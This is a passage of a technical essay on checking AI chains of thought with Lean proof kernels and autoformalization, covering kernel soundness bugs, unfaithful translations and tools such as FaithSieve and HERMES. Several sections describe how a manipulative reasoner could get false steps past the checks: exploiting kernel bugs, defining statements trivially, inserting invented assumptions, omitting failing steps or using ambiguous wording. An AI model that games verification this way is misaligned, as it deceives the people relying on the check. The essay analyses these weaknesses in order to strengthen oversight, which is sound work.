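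Comparator needs a further check, possibly by a person, when the submission is allowed to fill in definitions. Suppose the challenge is to supply a statement A, meant to be either "true" or "false", and to prove that the lift is permitted if and only if A. A reasoner can define A as "the lift is permitted", which makes the proof trivial. Every kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would not establish whether the lift is permitted.

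With two kernels, a false proof has to fool both. How often that happens depends on whether they have the same weaknesses, and the summer's bugs give a mixed answer:

| Fault in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested data types | Did not have it, but an old version fell to a different bug | Affected |
| Equality answers that depended on order | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
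| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
| Corrupted memory | Unaffected | Not reported, but uses the same runtime |

Kernels can fail together because one copies another. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". But nanoda has its own code and still accepted one of the August proofs. People who implement the same complicated rules may well overlook the same cases. The Collatz proof shows that an attacker who knows both programs can also combine a bug in one with an unrelated bug in the other. Using two kernels then gives less protection than the usual calculation suggests, even if their bugs are independent, because the attacker chooses which bugs to combine.

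The Lean Kernel Arena makes such weaknesses easier to find. In February, according to Breitner (2026), it had five separate checkers, three of them complete. By late November it was testing 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all the invalid proofs, but nine entries accepted at least one. Six accepted the same invalid proof, though these six include two pairs whose members share a name and probably much of their code. Lean4Lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Because developers can fix whatever the public tests reveal, a perfect score is better evidence that a checker is free of known bugs than that it is free of unknown ones.

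Testing cannot establish that the kernel is sound. As Kang and Kim point out, "the kernel is sound" is a claim about every possible input, and tests cover only the inputs somebody has tried. Stérin's test of the official kernel in March had found nothing. A mathematical proof could cover every input, and the Lean4Lean project includes work on the theory such a proof would need. Anyone completing the proof would have to account for every case in the code, which should expose a missing check. The proof would still rely on a model of how the program runs, so a proof about the source code alone would not rule out the corrupted memory. It would also rely on Lean's underlying logic being consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

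### How much belongs in the kernel?

Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, thinks that Lean's difficulties begin with its logic. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic after the Collatz affair, he argues that proof assistants built on rich type theories put too much into the kernel, the part that everyone must trust. Lean's kernel handles data types directly, including complicated nested ones. In systems of Isabelle's family, code outside the kernel constructs data types from simpler ingredients and has to prove that they behave properly, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem. He writes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that another would not surprise him.

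The bugs partly support his view. The Collatz bug and several of the August fixes concerned data types, which a smaller kernel would not have handled. But the memory fault and the GMP bugs had nothing to do with the richness of Lean's logic, and a simpler kernel running on faulty software could have similar bugs.

De Moura argues that the Collatz bug was a slip in the implementation and left the theory behind Lean intact. The team fixed it within hours of the report, and fooling a second kernel required a second bug. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the episode discredits proof assistants. However, the bug had been exploitable for longer than that, and users also have to install the fix, as the week-old version of nanoda showed. De Moura expects more such bugs because AI models are very good at exploiting them. "This is going to keep happening", he said (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

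In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole approach. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. In their view, formal checking only moves trust to a stack of software that nobody can fully inspect, from the kernel down to the compiler and the operating system. They also warn that one false result in a shared library could support any number of other false results. They overstate their case in two places. They attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean, but the postmortem found unrelated bugs. They also include the language model's reasoning among the things a user must trust, although a sound kernel makes that unnecessary.

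The trust has moved, as Kang and Kim agree, but they see the move as an improvement because every proof then depends on the same few assumptions, which many people can study for years. Readers of unchecked prose have to judge each argument afresh. The drawback is that anyone who finds a flaw in a shared assumption can exploit it repeatedly.

### A reasoner that searches for flaws

Kang and Kim's Proposer Independence, which makes acceptance equally reliable whoever proposes the proof, assumes that the check is correct. If the kernel has a bug, a better reasoner is better at finding false proofs that it accepts, so how reliable an acceptance is depends on how hard the reasoner searched and what it was rewarded for. Years of reliable use by honest mathematicians do not test a kernel against this kind of search.

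The Collatz proof was also unusually easy to notice, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts. One of them found the bug in three days. A false proof that an ordinary lift is permitted would not attract the same scrutiny.

A checker for chains of thought can be more restrictive than a proof assistant for research mathematics. The lift needs only whole-number arithmetic, comparisons and "if … then". If the reasoner may send only a finished proof in that small language, with no metaprograms and no new data types, it cannot reach the code behind the Collatz bug, but it can also express fewer arguments. When an argument needs the full language, the safest arrangement so far is Comparator with current versions of at least two separately written kernels.

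Keeping the proofs also helps, because when developers fix a bug, the user can run every stored proof through the corrected kernel and find the ones that no longer pass. This takes minutes even for a library as large as Mathlib. Rechecking is less useful when someone may have already acted on a faulty proof, for example by lifting a load with a crane.

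## Translating a step without changing its meaning

Even a kernel without bugs checks only the formal statement it receives, so a person or program must first translate the reasoner's sentence into that statement. Researchers call this autoformalization when a program does it. The second premise of the argument for a small checker is that this translation preserves the meaning of every step.

How much needs translating depends on what the reader wants to know. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes translating a statement from translating a whole proof. To establish that a theorem is true, a reader needs only a faithful translation of the statement, because any proof the kernel accepts will do, even one unrelated to the original argument. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated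 the problems by hand and the program then searched for proofs. To find out whether each step in a chain of thought is sound, a reader also needs a faithful translation of every step and of how the steps connect.

### How a translation can go wrong

In the lift example, a kinked cable counts at half its rating of 40 kN. A chain of thought might therefore contain the step "every cable with a kink counts at 20 kN". Here are some ways to translate it:

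| Change | Formal statement, in words | Does a proof of it establish the original? |
|---|---|---|
| None | For every cable, if it has a kink, it counts at 20 kN | Yes |
| Dropped condition | For every cable, it counts at 20 kN | Yes, but sound cables make it false, so it has no proof |
| Added condition | For every cable, if it has a kink and is rusty, it counts at 20 kN | No, because it does not cover kinked cables without rust |
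| Reversed condition | For every cable, if it counts at 20 kN, it has a kink | No |
| Changed quantifier | For at least one cable, if it has a kink, it counts at 20 kN | No, because any cable without a kink makes it true |
| Contradictory conditions | For every cable, if it has a kink and has no kink, it counts at 20 kN | No, because it is true whatever the cables count at |

The last statement is vacuously true: no cable can meet its conditions, so no cable can be an exception. The same proof would work with 2,000 kN in place of 20.

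A formal statement is stronger than the original step if it implies the step but the step does not imply it, and weaker in the opposite case. Dropping a condition makes a statement stronger, and adding one makes it weaker. Proving a stronger statement also proves the original, but proving a weaker one leaves part of the original unproved, so a translation that is too weak lets bad steps through. Disproving a weaker statement also disproves the original, but a stronger statement can be disproved by a case that the dropped condition excluded, even though the original step is correct. A translation that is too strong therefore causes false alarms.

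*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audits Lean translations of a textbook. A model checks whether each Lean statement implies the textbook's statement and whether the textbook's statement implies the Lean one. The translation scores 3, the top mark, if both hold. It scores 2 if the Lean statement is strictly stronger, and normally 1 if the Lean statement does not imply the textbook's.

Some changes of meaning are hard to see because the code looks right. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) explains that Lean defines division for every real number and sets y/0 to 0. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a translator uses natural numbers to write the lift's safety margin as the total minus the threshold. The margin is then 140 − 150 = 0 instead of −10, and Lean will prove that it is "at least 0", as it would for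 any load.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, found a similar case in a translated algebra exercise. The exercise asks for a proof that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. One of the two models judging the translation gave it 10 out of 10.

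### Wrong statements in formal benchmarks

Errors like these are common even in the collections used to test provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such collections, about 10,000 statements, with many problems appearing in several versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the conditions contradicted one another. More than half of these cases came from one collection, ProverBench, apparently because many of its problems were declared as axioms.

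People found other faults only by comparing the Lean code with the original problem. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version omitted the equality cases. Another collection expressed a minimality condition in a way that nothing could satisfy, which made the theorem vacuous.

Some of the wrong statements were too strong and others too weak. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one prover solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any before. A weak statement made a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős too easy, and the AI system Aristotle solved it with a trivial proof. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

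Some differences are harmless. One Lean theorem about linear maps omits the textbook's condition that the space has finite dimension. The theorem is still true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, although the audit criticises the omission and calls the condition essential. The Lean version is stronger than the textbook's, so a proof of it would establish both.

### Translators that correct mistakes

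Benchmark problems are mostly true statements. A checker for chains of thought also has to translate false ones, and keep them false. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, tested this with students in a university linear algebra course. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of one, and LeanSide handles it in stages, all of which use language models:

1. A preprocessor works out what ambiguous words refer to and splits the proof into its smallest separate claims.
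2. A second component writes one Lean statement for each claim, without trying to prove it.
3. A prover looks for a proof of each statement. If it finds them all, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem.
4. An "informalizer" translates each Lean statement back into English.

The student sees each step beside its English version, with a green mark if Lean has accepted a proof and an error message if not. The informalizer receives only the Lean code and error messages, not the student's proof, so it can't hide a mistranslation by repeating the student's words.

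Experts reviewed all 137 proofs that students submitted in the study sessions. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The system was about eleven times as likely to mistranslate an incorrect step as a correct one, and incorrect steps are where faithful translation matters most for checking. Even at the lower rate, a proof with 20 correct steps would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one unfaithful translation if errors were independent.

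One common cause of changed meaning, with 12 cases, was Lean's error messages. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes do not match. Lean rejects such a product as ill-formed. The model would then revise its statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake, even though it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning, mistakes included. The other main cause was vague writing, which the model sometimes translated into a stronger claim than the student had made.

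When the translation was faithful, the system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps and accepted one incorrect step. It accepted that step because the preprocessor had classified it as a repetition of a known fact, and LeanSide does not check such repetitions.

Students judged faithfulness fairly well, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. They usually missed the others because those steps had a green mark beside them and the students looked at the error messages first. In 11 rounds of revision, students found their own mistake by noticing that the English version differed from what they had written. Comparing the versions helps a student who wants to find the mistake, but a reader who did not write the argument has less reason to do it closely.

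Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this kind of error silent correction and measure it on a larger scale. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as error-free and had a model introduce a subtle error into each. If Lean can prove the translation of a corrupted step, the translator has almost certainly changed its meaning, since only about 2% of the corrupted steps were still valid. One original step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the corruption changed a correct value of 45 to 51. The translator Kimina had correctly declared x a real number in the original step, but declared it a natural number in the corrupted one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became vacuously true.

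All four specialised translators in the test often silently corrected errors. Goedel handled correct steps best, but it also corrected errors most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made them much less often. The test can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a program that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

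### FaithSieve and its test of meaning

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads a mathematical proof in prose and reports the first faulty step, or that there is none. It judges each translation into Lean before it uses Lean's result, because a correct Lean proof can mislead in two ways.

A Lean check can fail to match the original step in two ways. In a locality mismatch, Lean checks the wrong stretch of the argument. Suppose a proof derives b from a, and then c from b. A strong prover may find its own route from a to c even though the step from a to b is wrong. This does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether c is true, but it hides the faulty step. In a semantic mismatch, the Lean statement differs in meaning from the step.

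FaithSieve works as follows:

1. A language model splits each step into smaller ones, with instructions to leave every mistake in place.
2. The model arranges these in a tree of proof states. Each state lists what the proof may assume at that point and what it still has to show. If the proof treats odd and even values of m separately, for example, the tree forks, and each branch gains an assumption about m.
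3. The model rates how suspicious each move between states looks. It selects the earliest suspicious move and up to six moves before it.
4. Each selected move becomes one or more typed obligations, which are explicit claims that have to be true if the move is sound. For a fork, the obligation may be that the cases cover every possibility. A move that both introduces a fact and changes the goal produces two obligations, so that the proof cannot use the fact before the system has checked it.
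5. An ordinary program checks plain arithmetic. For other obligations, a model writes a Lean statement and a semantic checker, also a language model, scores its faithfulness. Only if the score is high enough does the system try to prove the statement or its negation.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a model weighs all the results and decides.

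The faithfulness score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

```
faithfulness = √(premise fidelity × conclusion fidelity) × holistic score
```

The checker lists the premises of the original claim, marks how well the Lean statement preserves each one, and averages the marks to get the premise fidelity. It marks the parts of the conclusion the same way. The holistic score averages five other marks, including whether the objects are the same, whether an implication runs in the right direction, and whether the statement is empty.

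Suppose the original claim has four premises: the lift has four cables, exactly one has a kink, a sound cable counts for 40 kN, and a kinked one counts for 20 kN. Its conclusion is that the total is 140 kN. If the Lean statement omits only the second premise, premise fidelity is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. With a conclusion fidelity of 1 and a holistic score of 0.9, the result is √0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

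This omission makes the statement too strong to prove, so at worst it causes a false alarm. An added premise is more dangerous. If the Lean statement keeps all four premises and adds that no cable has a kink, its premises contradict each other and it becomes vacuously true. The average covers only the original premises, so the checker has to notice the extra one and lower some other mark.

FaithSieve often accepts unfaithful translations. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. FaithSieve had accepted 105 of the faithful ones, but also 13 of the unfaithful ones. Of those 13, five had added or strengthened assumptions and six were vacuous or trivial. 89% of the accepted translations were faithful, largely because most of the 135 were. If half had been unfaithful, as might happen with a reasoner that exploits the translator, only about 58% of the accepted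 ones would have been faithful at the same acceptance rates.

FaithSieve still improved on its underlying model. Exact accuracy in the table is the share of proofs for which a system named the right first error, or correctly reported that there was none:

| | Olympiad: GPT-5.4 alone | Olympiad: FaithSieve | University: GPT-5.4 alone | University: FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 72.29% | 81.43% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
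| Correct proofs reported as faulty | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Faulty proofs accepted as correct | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

The gains came from fewer false alarms and more precise location of errors. FaithSieve accepted as many faulty olympiad proofs as GPT-5.4 did alone, and two more faulty university proofs. The last row matters most to a reader who wants protection from bad arguments, and it shows no improvement. The faulty proofs were also failed attempts at correct proofs by an older model, GPT-4o, and were not designed to exploit weaknesses in the translation.

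When Wang and colleagues relaxed the test of meaning, accuracy on the olympiad problems fell to 70.86%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone. When they removed the formal checks and kept the review of small steps, accuracy was 73.43%. So Lean's results helped only when the system filtered out at least some of the bad translations.

### Ways to check a translation

One common check is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) has a model do this after removing all comments from the code, so that the model can't copy the intended meaning from a comment when the code means something else. A second model compares the two versions, and further checks test the statement with numbers and look for vacuous truth. The comparison can be too coarse. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) measures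 how similar two sentences are by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "The cable is rated at 60 kN" and "the cable breaks at 60 kN" would probably score as very similar, even though they mean different things.

A model can also judge the Lean statement directly. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted. This is a good result for textbook mathematics. But the second judge added little, because Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all the systems tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two models' errors are correlated.

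A judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% of its rejections are correct. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this with two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of their translations, and a review by two other model runs found real errors in only four. One of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, so it partly reviewed its own work, but in nine cases Lean proved that statements GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

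Such a proof of equivalence is the only one of these checks that the kernel verifies. A prover tries to derive each of two formal statements from the other. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so 2 + 2 = 4 "implies" Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem is true anyway. The method therefore has to confirm that each proof uses the statement it starts from. With this safeguard, Zhang and colleagues certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. Equivalence helps only if someone already trusts one of the two statements, because it doesn't show that either one matches the English, and two translators that make the same mistake will produce equivalent statements.

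The remaining option is for a person to read the formal statement but not the proof. Mejari and colleagues recommend this, and it saves a lot of work for a famous theorem, because the statement may take one line and the proof millions. The reader must also understand the definitions the statement relies on. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had an independent model and an expert check each translation's meaning, followed by a second expert. Human readers also make mistakes. Three people reviewed Aristotle's translations, and any two of them agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations.

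Sometimes the original is imprecise. Mejari and colleagues translated a well-known textbook lemma about random noise and found that it could not be proved as worded, because it holds with probability 1 but not for every possible sequence of noise. The formal version is true only if the translator adds that qualification, so the reader has to decide what the textbook meant. A person can do this for one theorem, but for a chain of thought with fifty steps, reading the formal statements may take longer than reading the original argument.

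### Who may write the translation

If an unfaithful translation can make a bad step pass, the translator is part of the trusted base. This is a serious objection to the whole scheme, because nobody can inspect a language model's billions of parameters the way people inspect a kernel's code.

The objection only partly holds, because a translator has to preserve a step's meaning but doesn't need to know whether the step is true, which is a narrower task than judging the argument. The translation is also short enough for a reader to spot-check. But other language models do most of the checking. When a model translates a chain of thought and a kernel verifies the result, the kernel guarantees the logic of the translated steps, but only a model has judged whether they mean the same as the originals.

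The reasoner should not decide the final translation, since it could choose whatever statement it can prove. Using a separate model to translate prevents this, but that model still has to interpret the reasoner's prose, which the reasoner can make ambiguous. The switched meaning in the lift example is a good test. Suppose the chain of thought runs: "A sound cable has a capacity of 60 kN and the kinked one 30 kN, so the total is 210 kN. That exceeds 150 kN, so the lift is permitted." Here "capacity" can mean either the rating of 40 kN or the breaking strength of 60 kN.

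| How the translator handles "capacity" | What the kernel receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, with the chain's value | Capacity is 60 | Accepted, with a total of 210 |
| One quantity, with both values from the source | Capacity is 40, and capacity is 60 | Accepted, because the premises contradict each other |
| Silent correction of the first step only | "The total is 140", then "if the total is 210, the lift is permitted" | Both steps accepted separately |
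| Two quantities that someone defined beforehand | Rating is 40, breaking strength is 60, and the total adds up ratings | First step rejected |

Back-translation does not catch the first version. It returns "the cable has a capacity of 60 kN", which matches the chain of thought because the ambiguity was already there. To catch the error, a judge would have to compare the statement with the source document. A test for vacuous truth catches the second version, since nothing can equal both 40 and 60. A checker catches the third version if it requires the steps to be consistent with each other, because the second step needs a total of 210 and the first gives 140.

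The fourth version rejects the switch even if nobody notices it. Someone the reader trusts writes the facts, the definitions and the permission rule in advance. The reasoner, or any translator, may then write the steps using only those terms. It can still assert that the rating is 60 kN, but this is now an explicit false premise that anyone can check against the source, rather than a shift in the meaning of a word.

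This arrangement suits questions that recur in the same form, such as whether a crane may lift a load, because one careful set of definitions can cover thousands of cases. It is much harder to use when nobody knows in advance which concepts an argument will need.

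## How much reasoning can be formalized automatically

A few lines of Lean can express the lift example. Most reasoning is harder to translate, and the kernel can't check a step that nobody can translate. The protection a kernel offers therefore depends on coverage (the share of steps or results that have a formal statement and a proof) and on the resources needed to formalize and prove each one.

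In 2022, coverage was low even for short statements. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), language models translated competition problems into Isabelle's language, and 25.3% of the translations were perfectly correct. Training a prover on the translations still raised the share of a standard problem set it solved from 29.6% to 35.2%, perhaps because a model can learn how to write proofs even from proofs of the wrong theorem.

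### Checking a finished chain of thought

Three years later, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied the idea to every step of a chain of thought. Their system works on solutions that a model has already finished:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps, with instructions not to change anything, even where the solution is wrong.
2. GPT-4o either writes a Lean theorem that would justify the step or decides that the step needs no check.
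3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model of seven billion parameters, makes up to 16 attempts at a proof.
4. The step gets one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.
5. A very small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the whole solution, and the system combines this with the score from a process reward model.

In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 at 60% off, and the model gives the original price as $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and Lean proves from this that the original price is 36. Lean has checked the arithmetic, but the interpretation of "60% off" as multiplying by 0.4 came from GPT-4o.

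To measure coverage, Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 solve 500 competition problems, which produced 43,652 steps. GPT-4o wrote valid Lean statements for 30,809 of them (71%), and the prover proved 25,017 of those statements (81%), or 57% of all steps. Some of the remaining steps needed no proof because they only repeated or summarised something. However, a model acting as judge rated only 81% of the statements as good matches for the meaning of the step.

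The next table shows how often the final answer was right on 500 other competition problems. In the last three columns, the system chooses one of five solutions.

| Reasoner | Single solution | Process reward model chooses | Lean labels choose | Both choose (Safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 34.7% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8% | 49.7% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.1% | 60.0% |
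| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Most of the gain over a single solution comes from choosing among five. Adding Lean to the process reward model raised the score by 0.6 to 2.7 points, or about 3 to 14 problems out of 500. For Llama 3.1, combining the process reward model with an outcome model did almost as well, at 59.6%. Each step took about one attempt to translate into Lean and seven to prove. Liu and colleagues estimate that this requires four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model, and they concede that with equal compute the gain may sometimes be insignificant.

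The labels were only weakly related to whether the final answer was correct. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. This is partly because a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong even when every other step is provable.

### Checking while the model reasons

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a system first released in November 2025, checks steps during reasoning. The reasoner can pause and submit a step to a tool. A model of eight billion parameters translates the step into Lean, and a language model compares a back-translation with the original. Another model of the same size then tries to prove both the Lean statement and its negation. The tool returns a verdict of correct, incorrect or unverified, and the reasoner can continue, revise the step or try another approach. The tool also stores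 proved steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as premises for later checks.

Lean proved 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, and 76% on the harder AIME 2025. Human reviewers judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. These figures leave out any step that the reasoner never submitted or the tool could not translate, so coverage of the whole chain is lower. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the tool 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME.

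Accuracy rose for all three reasoners, including on HARDMath2, a set of graduate problems in applied mathematics:

| Reasoner | MATH-500 alone | With HERMES | AIME alone | With HERMES | HARDMath2 alone | With HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 91.2% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 97.2% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 23.2% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 98.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 25.6% | 33.6% |

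Ospanov and colleagues describe the rise from 50% to 70% on AIME as a 40% improvement, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to six problems out of 30. Compared with the best method of choosing among five ordinary solutions, HERMES solved three more problems with DeepSeek-V3.2, one more with o3-mini and the same number with Qwen3-8B. It had a clearer advantage in computation, using about 80% less than those methods, even counting the translator and the prover, because it writes one solution instead of five.

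HERMES is designed to help a reasoner that aims for correct answers. The reasoner chooses which steps to submit and writes their context, including the assumptions. In the lift example, a manipulative reasoner could list the invented exemption as an assumption, and the tool would accept a total of 160 kN. The reasoner could also leave out any step it expected to fail. To protect against manipulation, something other than the reasoner has to choose both the steps and the assumptions.

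### What "not proved" can mean

Suppose a checker cannot prove the correct step "the total is 140 kN". The translation may have lost the premise that exactly one cable has a kink, so that neither the statement nor its negation follows. Or the translation may be right and the prover may have run out of attempts. The checker would also find no proof of a false step, such as "the total is 160 kN". Safe gives all three cases the same label. HERMES can identify some false steps by proving their negation, but a mistranslation can also make the negation of a correct step provable.

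The main cause of failure depends on how many attempts the system allows. Bad translations caused more than 60% of failures when Ospanov and colleagues allowed only one attempt at translation, and 10% or less when they allowed more. The prover caused up to 95% of failures when it had only one attempt at a proof.

A weak prover also makes "not proved" weak evidence that a step is false. Suppose 5 steps in 100 are false and the prover fails on 15% of the true ones. It leaves about 19 steps unproved, and only 5 of them are false. If it fails on only 2% of the true steps, it leaves about 7 unproved, and 5 of those are false. A better prover therefore makes "not proved" stronger evidence of an error, even with the same kernel.

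Rejecting every solution with an unproved step would discard many correct solutions. At the rate HERMES achieved on AIME, a solution with ten translated steps would have about a 6% chance of passing in full if the steps were independent. The actual pass rate is probably higher because failures cluster in certain subjects, but many correct solutions would still fail.

### Whole results in 2026

A prover that works on a whole result is free to choose its own route, and it can work for days.

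The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens (words or parts of words). The proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 200,000 tokens each, whereas HERMES allowed 8,192 tokens for an entire problem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the agents succeeded only with a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. Its companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, adds that humans wrote none of the Lean except the one-line goal.

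Smaller theorems take far fewer resources to formalize. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

New results often come with Lean proofs, but the proofs are not always complete. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, about 45% came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, has Lean code only for a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result, and OpenAI never claimed it had. OpenAI's catalogue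 of formalizations lists its own review status as "unchecked", as Kang and Kim note, and in mid-November Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically compared the Lean statements with the papers or compiled all the code. The post gives no reason to expect failures, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and again only part of the work had been formally checked. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers claim infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). Readers who see "checked in Lean" on a set of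 papers therefore need to find out which claims it covers.

Published prices are scarce and hard to interpret. OpenAI released ten other results with Lean proofs in August. Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 each, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts it at roughly $2,000 for all ten. Both figures are for finding the solutions, so they don't show what formalization alone would cost. As Willison points out, they also exclude what OpenAI spent on problems it failed to solve.

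### Proofs about software

Software is easier to formalize than prose because a program is already written in a formal language and doesn't have to be translated from English. Somebody still has to state what the program should do.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from a Google programme that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. A proof can go further than such testing and establish, for example, that a test program will not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library.

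Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, the core of a small operating system used in teaching. The work took 102 days with Claude Code, including building their method from scratch. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of program, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor's standard formal description, which they had planned to trust.

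They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them, but they laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents came to about three times the length of the paper. They also had to be careful about what the final theorem meant. It establishes that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it responds.

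### What still limits coverage

A translator can use only concepts that somebody has defined. Ospanov and colleagues report that Mathlib has more than 56,000 entries for algebra but only about 5,800 for geometry. In the samples they sorted by subject, geometry made up 7 of 100 proved steps and 30 of 100 unproved ones. De Moura estimates in slides that Mathlib lacks fewer than 1,000 of the definitions needed to cover modern research mathematics, but some of these are very large. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

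AI can write the missing definitions, but somebody has to check them. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, since a mistake would probably have made the statement false. This is decent evidence for a famous theorem that mathematicians already believe, but it is much weaker when a reasoner writes both the definitions and an unfamiliar conclusion.

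Long proofs can also be difficult to check. When Anthropic asked the author to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sceptic without such a machine has to rely on someone else to check the proof.

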